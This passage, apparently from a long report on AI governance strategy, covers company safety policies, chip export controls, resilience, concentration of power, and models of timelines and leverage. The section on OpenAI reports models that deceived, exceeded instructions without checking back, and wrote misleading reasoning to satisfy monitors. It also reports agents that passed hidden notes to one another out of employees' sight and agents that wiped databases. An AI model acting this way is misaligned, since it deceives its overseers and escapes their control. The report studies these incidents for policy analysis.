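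Practitioners also disagree about whether to work at AI companies. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, urged people at these companies to seriously consider quitting to work on government policy. Carlsmith replies to this kind of argument that companies are well placed to produce credible evidence of danger, which anyone who wants to restrain them will need. He adds that somebody has to do the safety work that a pause would allow time for. Both points are sound for researchers but weaker for a company's policy staff, whose employer has the most to lose from strict rules.

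### Whether a company would hold back a dangerous model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a blunter objection in the discussion of his 2023 post, *What I would do if I were working on AI governance*. He could not find a mechanism by which a company's internal governance would keep a dangerous model from being built or released. He had thought there was a small chance that such governance would matter, until OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Wentworth said he would reconsider if OpenAI ended up with a board that sometimes said no and got its way.

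He preferred legal liability. If companies had to pay for the harm their models cause, fear of lawsuits would drive their decisions, and legislators could then adjust the law to reward real safety. He thought this would be much easier than getting a company to create from scratch a process that could block a release. One reader worried that companies would focus on whatever might get them sued and ignore what was actually safe. Another pointed out that courts judge negligence partly by what careful firms do, so one or two companies with good practices could raise the legal standard for all the others. On that view, company governance can be useful even if it never blocks a release by itself.

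When Wentworth wrote, Anthropic already had a candidate mechanism in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would not train or release a model beyond a given level of capability until it had the matching safeguards. The policy changed what the company built. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025.

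Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, explaining that one company might not be able to achieve the most demanding safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they conclude that honesty about this is better than a promise nobody would keep. They also note that under the new policy Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

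Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded company safety commitments are now worthless. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to mistake the commitments for binding promises. This defence largely supports Wentworth's view, because a mechanism that a company can remove when it becomes expensive won't stop a dangerous model that is worth a lot of money.

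On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that OpenAI had committed in that document to pausing development at this level. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under a new rule, if a monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

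In September the company went further and cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back. So Wentworth's mechanism now exists. A company writes down a limit in advance, tests its models against it, and gives somebody the authority to block a release.

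It has held only under fairly easy conditions, though. The August pause came after OpenAI's models had already attacked other companies. Before the attack, its agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Both decisions also depended on tests that revealed the problem, and more capable models may hide such problems better. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced models already write misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy monitors.

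A company that cancels a release also still has the model. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when doing so is costly. So far, a company has given up a product launch, but none is known to have held back for a year while a rival sold something equally capable.

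### National advantage

Advocates of national advantage want the United States and its allies to reach the most powerful AI first. Their usual tool is export controls on chips. Without enough advanced chips, Chinese companies have to train smaller models or train them more slowly, and the American lead grows. A country that is well ahead has time to test its models carefully and build defences against its rivals, and it can set the terms of any later agreement.

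Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed the most ambitious version. He thinks the US government will eventually have to forbid private companies from working on transformative AI and run its own national programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Other advocates would leave development to companies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the West must keep control over the direction of AI because it is so unusual, and must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

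The best argument for this position is that if the technical problems are solved and people keep control of AI, whoever leads may shape the world for a very long time. An authoritarian government would probably shape it badly. Even researchers who work mostly on other dangers give this argument weight. Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the greater influence of governments like China's as the main reason to expect a worse future if AI takes until the 2040s to automate its own research.

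Critics say that a policy of trying to win an AI race creates that race. The value of a longer lead also depends on how the leading developers use it, which export controls do not determine. Suppose that chip controls lengthen an American lead from six months to twelve. If American developers spend the extra six months testing their models, the controls have made everyone safer. If they use the time to pull further ahead, and Chinese developers cut their own testing to catch up, the controls have made both countries' models more dangerous.

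Advocates can answer that rival governments would race anyway, as Karnofsky does about companies. This is plausible for a government that sees AI as a military necessity, but less so for one that mainly fears falling permanently behind, since an agreement to slow down could relieve that fear. The controls might even help bring about such an agreement if the United States used them to bargain, as LawAI suggests doing with trade. But officials would have to be willing to loosen the controls in exchange for a deal, and those who want to win the race would refuse.

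Some also doubt that the United States has much of a lead to protect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think chip controls are a modest and defensible way to stay ahead in innovation. But they think the controls do far less to prevent others from getting dangerous capabilities, because publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. Amodei is more confident of the American lead. Both sides could check this by measuring how long rivals take to match each new American model. A lag of three months would leave very little time for caution.

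### Resilience and ordinary regulation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They reject the idea that it is like a new species that people may fail to control. They want governments to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do a lot of damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

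The essay makes two arguments that readers often treat as one. The first, about jobs and economic growth, is that a new capability changes the economy slowly because people have to build products around it, reorganise workplaces and satisfy regulators. The second concerns misuse, where this delay offers no protection because criminals do not have to wait for workplaces to reorganise. This argument relies instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on what governments do to improve it.

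*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, develops the second argument. Governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures would reduce the damage an attacker could do with any AI model, wherever it came from.

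Narayanan and Kapoor call the alternative nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been costly, but it has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI. The main techniques are public, and a determined state can match the leading models within months. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

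Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from the history of computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems being tested, and software became safer. The US government once tried to restrict encryption, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

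MIRI would answer that advanced chips are such an obstacle. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Inspectors could plausibly detect the training of the world's most capable model, but matching it some months later takes fewer chips. Chip controls might therefore hold back the most advanced models but fail to keep last year's capabilities from criminals.

Thompson's own objection is that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and nobody can prepare for an unknown attack. Resilience measures offer more protection than this suggests, because someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however good the AI's advice, and governments can guard access to these now.

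The argument from history is weaker when AI systems act against human wishes of their own accord. Secure servers would have helped Hugging Face whether its attackers were people or AI agents. But the argument depends on defenders being able to use and trust the same tools as attackers. If the most capable models are untrustworthy, a hospital that relies on them for its defence has made its problem worse. This is probably why many readers, as *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges, find the paper persuasive about jobs but not about safety.

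The other weakness of resilience is that it takes time to build. If open models are only months behind the frontier, hospitals have only months to prepare for each new kind of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all of these. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and object mainly to licensing and other limits on what companies may release.

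Practitioners who prioritize present harms such as discrimination and fraud often support similar policies for different reasons. These harms have identifiable victims, and existing law already covers many of them, so regulators can start work without settling any argument about superintelligence. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* is an example of this approach that companies and civil society groups agreed on. Its steering committee included people from Google, Microsoft, IBM and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The paper cites AI therapists that operated without safeguards, private conversations that became public, and AI agents that wiped entire databases. Its priorities include monitoring for agents, better documentation, public literacy and help for workers, but they do not include AI takeover.

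People who fear an AI takeover reply that such lists direct scarce political attention to problems that society would survive. That is a fair complaint about some items, since better labels on synthetic images would do nothing to stop hostile AI agents. But monitoring would help, because an agency that learned to trace why an AI agent deleted a database would be better prepared to notice one doing something worse.

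### Preventing concentration of power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Someone who controlled enough capable AI might not need them. Forethought, a research group that studies this danger, describes extreme concentration of power as a handful of people controlling most of the world's resources. Such concentration would leave little room for different moral views to compete or bargain, and would probably favour people with few scruples.

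The danger that people will use AI to seize power remains even if researchers solve alignment. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants would not take over on its own, but it would be useful to someone organising a coup. The available safeguards therefore restrict the people who give the orders. Companies and governments could require several people to approve sensitive uses of their strongest models, and let outsiders inspect the records. Developers could also train models to refuse to help with an unlawful seizure of power. Carlsmith cites misuse by people seeking power as one reason the written rules for a model's behaviour matter.

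Some safety proposals could concentrate power. Mills reports that people in the industry are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies that build them and sell only limited products based on them. That might keep dangerous tools from criminals, but it would also give a few executives sole use of the most powerful AI systems. Aschenbrenner's proposed national project raises the same worry about how much power a president would hold.

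The obvious remedy for concentrated power is to spread access to AI models more widely, but critics object that this gives more people dangerous models and adds competitors to the race. People worried about concentration can reply that oversight is easier to share than the models themselves. A single laboratory accountable to a court, a legislature and outside inspectors is less threatening than three accountable to nobody. Shared oversight works only while the overseers can make the laboratory obey, and a successful coup would end that ability.

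Regulation could reduce the concentration of power or add to it. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce it, because frontier companies now largely set their own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licensing would give governments lasting control over what people may build and publish. One example that worries them is the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The two concerns are compatible. A regulator that courts can overrule takes some power from the companies but does not hold all of it, whereas an emergency order would move that power to the executive.

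The priority of preventing a coup depends heavily on the chance of AI takeover. Preventing a coup improves the future only if people are still in charge, so Forethought multiplies the benefit by the probability of avoiding takeover. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10 per cent would discount the value of the work by a tenth, while someone who puts it at 90 per cent would discount it by nine tenths and would sensibly work on something else.

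The table compares the five positions, including how success for one could set back another.

| Position | Whom it tries to move | By when it must work | Belief it depends on most | Position it may undermine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | Legislators and regulators | Before companies train models that they cannot safely contain | Officials can recognise a dangerous model in time | Preventing concentration of power, if one agency decides who may build AI |
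| Work inside companies | Executives, and through them rival companies | Before each major training run or release | A company will accept real losses while its rivals advance | Binding duties, if voluntary promises make a law look unnecessary |
| National advantage | National security and trade officials | Before rivals can make enough advanced chips of their own | The leading country will use its lead to be careful | Preventing concentration of power, if a single national project wins |
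| Resilience and ordinary regulation | Legislators, public services and suppliers of dangerous materials | Within months of each new capability, before it spreads | Defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do | National advantage, if open models that help defenders also help rival states |
| Preventing concentration of power | Governments, armed forces and company boards | Before AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs | People will keep control of AI, so it matters which people | National advantage, if it blocks a centralised project |

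## Arguments and calculations about timelines and leverage

The invented colleagues Ruth and Tomas disagreed only about when AI will arrive. Real practitioners also disagree about leverage, and therefore about which arrival dates to prepare for. They have debated arrival dates for years but have only recently tried to calculate leverage, and small changes to the inputs to these calculations can reverse the resulting advice.

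### Whether the right actions depend on timelines

*Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Miles Brundage, 2022) argued that people expected too much from forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, AI as capable as people at most mental work) would arrive. Brundage, who then did policy work at OpenAI, accepted that someone who expects AGI in one year should act differently from someone who expects it in a hundred. But he thought most of the right actions are the same between those extremes. Companies need to assess their models' risks more rigorously and coordinate with one another, governments need competent staff and a start on serious regulation, and researchers need to do basic safety and policy work. Much of this is useful whenever AGI arrives. For example, a careful assessment of a current model may prevent harm now, and it gives the assessors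 practice for a more dangerous model later.

A reader offered a counterexample in which some projects, such as funding a preferred AI company, could absorb all the money that effective altruists have. If AGI were twice as likely within ten years, the result of such a project would be twice as likely to be used, which would justify paying twice as much for it. Brundage agreed that spending on this scale could depend more on timelines than the policy work he had in mind did.

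Five months later, Siméon Campos (simeon_c 2022) replied in *AGI Timelines in Governance* that a difference in timelines of more than a couple of years does change what people should do. He mainly compared AGI arriving before 2030 with AGI arriving after 2030.

| | If AGI arrives before 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| What Campos expected | An organisation already trying to build AGI succeeds (85%). National policy has no strong positive effect (70%). A few suppliers still control computing power (60%). | More companies join the race (90%), and so do some governments (80%). China is likelier to lead than before 2030 (85%). |
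| Work that becomes more promising | Promoting a security mindset inside AI companies (85%), outreach to senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%), company governance (75%), avoiding publicity about the danger (60%) | General community building (90%), building a safety community in China (80%), working with national governments (65%) |

The percentages in the bottom row are Campos's confidence that the work is more promising in one case than in the other, not chances of success.

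He reasoned that governments are slow, and that the American government would probably not take strong measures until the public demanded them, which could take more than seven years. New companies would lack the leaders' expertise, so one of fewer than 15 existing organisations would probably build an early AGI. Outsiders could try to influence each of these organisations directly. After 2030 there might be more than 50 companies, too many to approach one by one.

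Campos used "strong measures" to mean something like forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training. California's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks falls well short of that, so his prediction about policy has held up so far. His advice against publicity has held up less well, because he limited it to a time when governments knew little about AGI, and that time ended well before OpenAI began asking Congress for mandatory tests.

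One reader objected that timelines are so uncertain that almost nobody can defend having a single date in mind. Moving the median of a broad distribution by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, so two people whose medians differ by that much should behave almost alike. The reader preferred to ask which strategies will turn out to have helped if AGI arrives in 2030. Campos agreed that large funders should consider their full distribution, but he thought this was too much work for one person or a small organisation. He thought it more practical for them to aim to have solved their own part of the problem by a chosen year.

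Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasts, because he came to think that most policymakers act only on problems that look urgent. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, published in December 2024 on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, he urged readers to help within months instead of planning to have an impact several years later. He wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, a deadline that Congress missed. Much as in 2022, he called for regulation, expert staff in government and better safety practices at companies. But he now put protecting models from theft first, and thought there was no time for thousands more papers on the next steps. His case suggests that shorter timelines affect how people rank interventions more than which interventions they support.

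### Reasons to plan for early or late arrival

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the main considerations on each side. Several favour planning for AI to arrive early. Fewer people will have had a chance to work on the problem by then, so each person's work makes more difference. They can also plan better, because they know roughly who will build the technology and how, and which governments will be in office. Someone who prepares for 2028 can change plans if AI hasn't arrived by then, but someone who prepared for 2040 can't recover the lost years if it arrives in 2028.

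Most of the danger may also lie in scenarios where AI arrives early. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent if AI arrives in the earliest fifth of a person's probability distribution over arrival dates, and 5 per cent otherwise. The total risk is 12 per cent, and two thirds of it comes from that earliest fifth. Delaney calls this consideration "firefighting".

There are also arguments for focusing on longer timelines. Many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, cannot be hurried. People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen may do better with its successors. The best possible futures may also require years of preparation. However, China is more likely to be leading AI development if timelines are longer, which Delaney counts as a reason against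 focusing on them.

The last reason for planning for late arrival applies to pessimists. Work that doubles the odds of survival adds about 1 percentage point if the chance of survival starts at 1 per cent, but about 13 if it starts at 20 per cent. Someone who thinks that early arrival means almost certain disaster should therefore focus on preparing for late arrival, where their work can still make a difference. This may help explain why MIRI campaigns for a halt, which would create the longer timelines in which it sees some hope.

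Two people with the same AI timelines can thus have reason to plan for different arrival dates because they disagree about the level of risk. An optimist who sees a small overall risk, mostly in the near term, has reason to plan for early arrival, while a pessimist has reason to plan for late arrival.

Delaney finds the reasons for early arrival a bit stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a person gives AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving. Delaney still thinks people with the same beliefs should specialise, with employees of frontier developers and officials in key posts concentrating on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates. A reader asked for a grid of specific interventions and arrival dates, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Campos's table partly provides this, but it has only two columns and compares the dates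 with each other, so it does not show which work is best within either column.

### Planning for a broad range of dates

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, recommends holding "broad timelines" rather than choosing between short and long ones. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, so anyone who holds a narrow range has to assume that many of their peers are wrong. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three to a hundred years away. These estimates are for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

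The forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. According to Ord, his median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2030, but he left a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. He put 28 per cent on its arrival in the present American presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after that and 24 per cent on later terms. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65 per cent of the probability. Delaney's rule also gives different answers for different people, since the 30th percentile falls around the start of 2029 for Kokotajlo but some time in the 2030s for Ord.

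Ord concludes that people who already work on AI risk should be less attached to plans that fit today's companies and politicians, because the leading companies and politicians may have changed by 2035. By then, American export controls might even have helped China by giving it thirteen years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. Ord also concludes that people in the field should keep some slow projects going, such as founding an organisation, training students or starting a research field.

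Ord's example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of its value if leverage is the same in every scenario. If work ready in time for the early scenarios did three times as much good there, the book would keep only about 57 per cent of the value of an equally good project that took effect at once. Ord allows for this, and says that the present neglect of AI safety sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to have an effect, and would otherwise be someone's best, is still the best about half the time.

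Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted Ord's main point but replied that most people should still target short timelines. He estimated about a 25 per cent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. He also thought that early scenarios offer more leverage, partly for reasons on Delaney's list and partly because people think more practically about a danger when it is close. He added that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, but the reverse is less true. He thought the best objection was that many people should be improving the future that follows if humans keep control, and that such work may have more leverage on longer timelines. He disagreed with this objection but was very uncertain.

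Ord and others also disagree about what the field is already doing. In *Propose a debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) asked Effective Altruism Forum users what they should debate, and Ord proposed that effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines. He wrote that their preparation for early AI was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". In his essay on broad timelines, however, he said only that there was a risk of this and that it is hard to know everything people are working on.

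Another commenter had the opposite concern, that many researchers study questions other than alignment as if they had decades, and almost none of them ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. The commenter also argued that the field was doing too little to delay AI, which they saw as the obvious response to having too little time.

Ord and this commenter could both be right about different parts of the field. A team may call for urgent work while its own research takes ten years to reach a minister. To check, someone would have to sort the field's grants and staff by when their work is meant to have an effect. Delaney has suggested this kind of analysis, but until someone does it, claims that the field hedges too much or too little are impressions.

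Some individuals seem to treat a median date as a deadline. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the head of PauseAI US describes people who abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which turns out to be worse. Suppose one campaign does 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, while a faster one does 2 units every year, and both stop being useful once transformative AI arrives. The slower campaign is the better choice unless the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2029 is above 50 per cent, and few of the forecasters mentioned here would put it that high.

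### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill had already examined the case that worried Greenblatt. They compare three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each one, an effort can make an AI takeover less likely or improve the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup. They model the value of these as follows.

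Takeover impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of a future without takeover

Trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

In the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, Taylor and MacAskill measure value on a scale from 0, for a future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. Arguments about leverage usually consider only how much takeover risk someone can remove. Taylor and MacAskill add that preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes control.

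Each of them guessed four probabilities for each date to estimate the value of a future without takeover. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on things having gone well in the rows above.

| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
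| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product: value of a future without takeover | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration here means that fewer than 20 people are in control. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if they would lead people who reflected well to a near-best future. The last row covers societies that fix their values too early or suppress important ideas, and groups that fail to reach bargains that would benefit them all.

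Taylor's reasoning about concentration explains why the middle date does best. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it does, which contributes about 19 percentage points of risk. China has a 10 per cent chance of such an advantage, with a risk of about 50 per cent, which adds another 5 points. By 2035 the American contribution falls to 5.5 points, because AI progress is probably slower and institutions have had time to prepare. The Chinese contribution rises to 15 points, because China is more likely to be ahead.

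The model's thresholds follow from these products. Taylor's value, to two decimal places, is 0.27 for 2035 and 0.21 for 2027, so cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0027 in the 2035 scenario and 0.0021 in the 2027 one. To do as much good in 2027 as a one-point cut does in 2035, someone would have to cut the risk by 1.29 points. This is 29 per cent more, which is the threshold on Taylor's values. MacAskill's values give a threshold of 54 per cent. Without rounding, the thresholds are 31 and 56 per cent.

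The note gives Taylor's value for 2045 as 0.14, but the four printed factors multiply to 0.157. The ratio of Taylor's 2035 value to the 2045 value is therefore about 1.75, not 1.93. Without rounding, MacAskill's ratio rises from 1.58 to 1.62. The year 2035 still ranks first, and someone choosing between the two dates should plan for 2045 only if they could remove 62 to 75 per cent more risk then, rather than the published 58 to 93 per cent.

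Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the vaguest rows. If only concentration of power and other catastrophes are counted, 2035 would be just about 4 per cent better than 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 6 per cent better by MacAskill's. The rest of the lead depends on whose values would prevail and how well people would reflect and bargain. Taylor calls these numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about the last row.

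MacAskill's and Taylor's figures have similar ratios, but their overall levels differ by a factor of four or five. This difference has little effect on which date to plan for, but it matters a great deal when choosing which problem to work on. If a future without takeover is worth only 0.04 to 0.07, as MacAskill thinks, preventing takeover secures very little of the possible value, and there is a lot to gain by improving what comes afterwards. Taylor's figures give more reason to work on preventing takeover.

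The thresholds also don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one has to double the thresholds. They should plan for 2027 only if they could remove about 2.6 times as much risk in that scenario as in the 2035 one, using Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times as much using MacAskill's.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately remove enough extra risk to justify planning for early arrival. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six, and funders might by then be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. But governments would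 probably also be spending more, leaving fewer excellent opportunities.

The advice changes for people who want to improve a future without takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because the field will have grown and institutions will have more warning. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70 per cent in a 2027 scenario and 85 per cent in a 2045 scenario, the same improvement is worth about a fifth more in the later one. They don't know whether improvements will be easier to make by then, because researchers will understand the problem better but may have lost their current access to leading companies. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for dates around 2045.

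Two colleagues who agree about when AI will arrive might therefore plan for dates almost twenty years apart if one fears an AI takeover and the other fears a coup. This makes it harder to tell factual disagreements from other kinds. If the colleague who fears a coup starts a fifteen-year project, others may infer that they have long timelines, though the reason is a different view of which harm to work on.

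Neither author trusts the numbers much. They had expected the future to look better on longer timelines, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely China would then be to lead. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the shortest timelines first. They want readers to include the value of the future after avoiding takeover in the calculation.

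### Whether to take a master's degree

In Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what*, Trevor Levin works through one person's career choice. The person could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or study for a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40 per cent more effective each year from 2029 to the end of 2036.

The simplest method assumes a single arrival date for transformative AI. If that date is the end of 2033, starting now gives seven years of work. Getting a degree first leaves five years at 1.4 times the effect, which also comes to seven, so the two options are equal. With a full distribution of arrival dates, the degree is only slightly better.

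Levin then considers when the most important decisions about AI are made, rather than when AI arrives. Some of these decisions have probably been made already, and others will come after AI has transformed the economy. Levin takes rough shares for each period, which Greenblatt endorsed, multiplies them by weights for leverage, and rescales them to total 100 per cent.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Weight for leverage | Share after weighting |
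|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

With the unweighted shares, the student loses 15 points by missing the period before 2029. The degree then adds 40 per cent to the 45 points in the next two periods, a gain of 18, so it is worth taking. With the weighted shares, the student loses about 44 points by studying and gains only about 17. Levin concludes that it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose".

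The weights come from Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey of its own staff, which asked a slightly different question. Levin calls the use of its median answers crude and says the weights may be totally wrong. The result depends on the weight of 3, because the loss from studying is 15 times that weight while the gain is always 18. The degree comes out ahead only if the weight is below 1.2. The calculation therefore favors the degree for someone who thinks work before 2029 has only a tenth more leverage than work in the following years, but not for someone who thinks it has twice as much.

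The result depends less on how long the degree helps. If it still helped after 2036, the gain would rise to about 23 points and the advice would change at a weight of about 1.6, still well below 3. The result depends more on how much the degree helps. At a weight of 3, it would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth the two years.

The result also depends on how much importance the early period gets. If Greenblatt had given it 20 per cent instead of 15 and taken the difference from the years after 2036, studying would lose the student 20 points and gain 18, so the degree would be the worse choice even without extra weight for leverage. Forecasts of AI capability have recently moved by more than this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028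 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. The chance of automation differs from decision importance, but a similar change in the importance shares would decide the student's choice.

Levin does not advise everyone against studying. A degree is a fairly flexible investment because it remains useful if AI arrives late. Research aimed at a distant arrival is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what the technology and its makers will be like by then.

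### What the calculations can settle

The two calculations can be roughly combined. Levin's weight of 3 compares work before 2029 with work between 2029 and 2036. If it measures only how much takeover risk a person can remove, then under the Forethought model it is too high, because a future without takeover is worth less if AI arrives early. Dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.3 or 1.9. Both are above 1.2, so a student who wants to prevent an AI takeover should still start work.

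For a student who wants to prevent AI-enabled coups, the weight might be below 1, since Taylor and MacAskill expect that kind of work to have more leverage later. If so, the student should take the degree, even with the same timelines and job offer. The choice depends on whether the student shares that expectation. Greenblatt would disagree with it, and the Forethought recommendation is tentative.

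Models of timelines and leverage are mainly useful for turning disagreements about timelines into questions about thresholds. Many people can say whether they think work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work, even though nobody can say whether it has exactly three times as much. Two colleagues who disagree about how much more leverage earlier work has can compare their answers to that question instead of arguing about whether timelines are short.

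The models provide much weaker evidence that early work has more leverage. Levin relies on Greenblatt for the timelines, the importance shares and the arguments for giving early work more weight, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The median from the 2024 survey adds other people's judgments, but they were answering a different question, before two years of rapid progress.

Forecasters can update their timelines as new evidence arrives. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's next update shortened its timelines only slightly. By the end of 2028, everyone will know whether such a system exists.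 Estimates of leverage are harder to check. Nobody will know whether a year of policy work in 2027 did three times as much good as a year in 2033, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that work.

Levin's weights also apply to the choice facing one additional worker. Part of the case for weighting an early arrival heavily is that few people are now preparing for one, so the weight should fall as more people do. A funder who moved an entire budget based on the current weight would move too much. Levin isn't sure that the field's present division of effort is far from the weighted shares. If it is close, there is little reason for a large shift in either direction.

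These models also don't rank interventions. They help someone choose a period to prepare for, but not whether to pursue a treaty, a law or a job at an AI company during it. A campaigner for a halt and a policy adviser at Anthropic could both accept Levin's shares and still spend the next two years on opposite sides of the same bill.

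## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Surveys collect the judgments of many more people than the few behind calculations like Levin's. Three surveys since 2022 directly address which AI risk work should come first. Rethink Priorities surveyed AI governance specialists in 2022. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events for effective altruists, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023 and the attendees of a summit on existential risk in 2026.

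### The 2022 survey of governance goals

Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, which Rethink Priorities ran because it thought limited strategic clarity was holding AI governance back. Rethink Priorities invited people it believed knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, so a civil servant who handles complaints about biased hiring software was unlikely to be on the list. Of those invited, 47 per cent replied.

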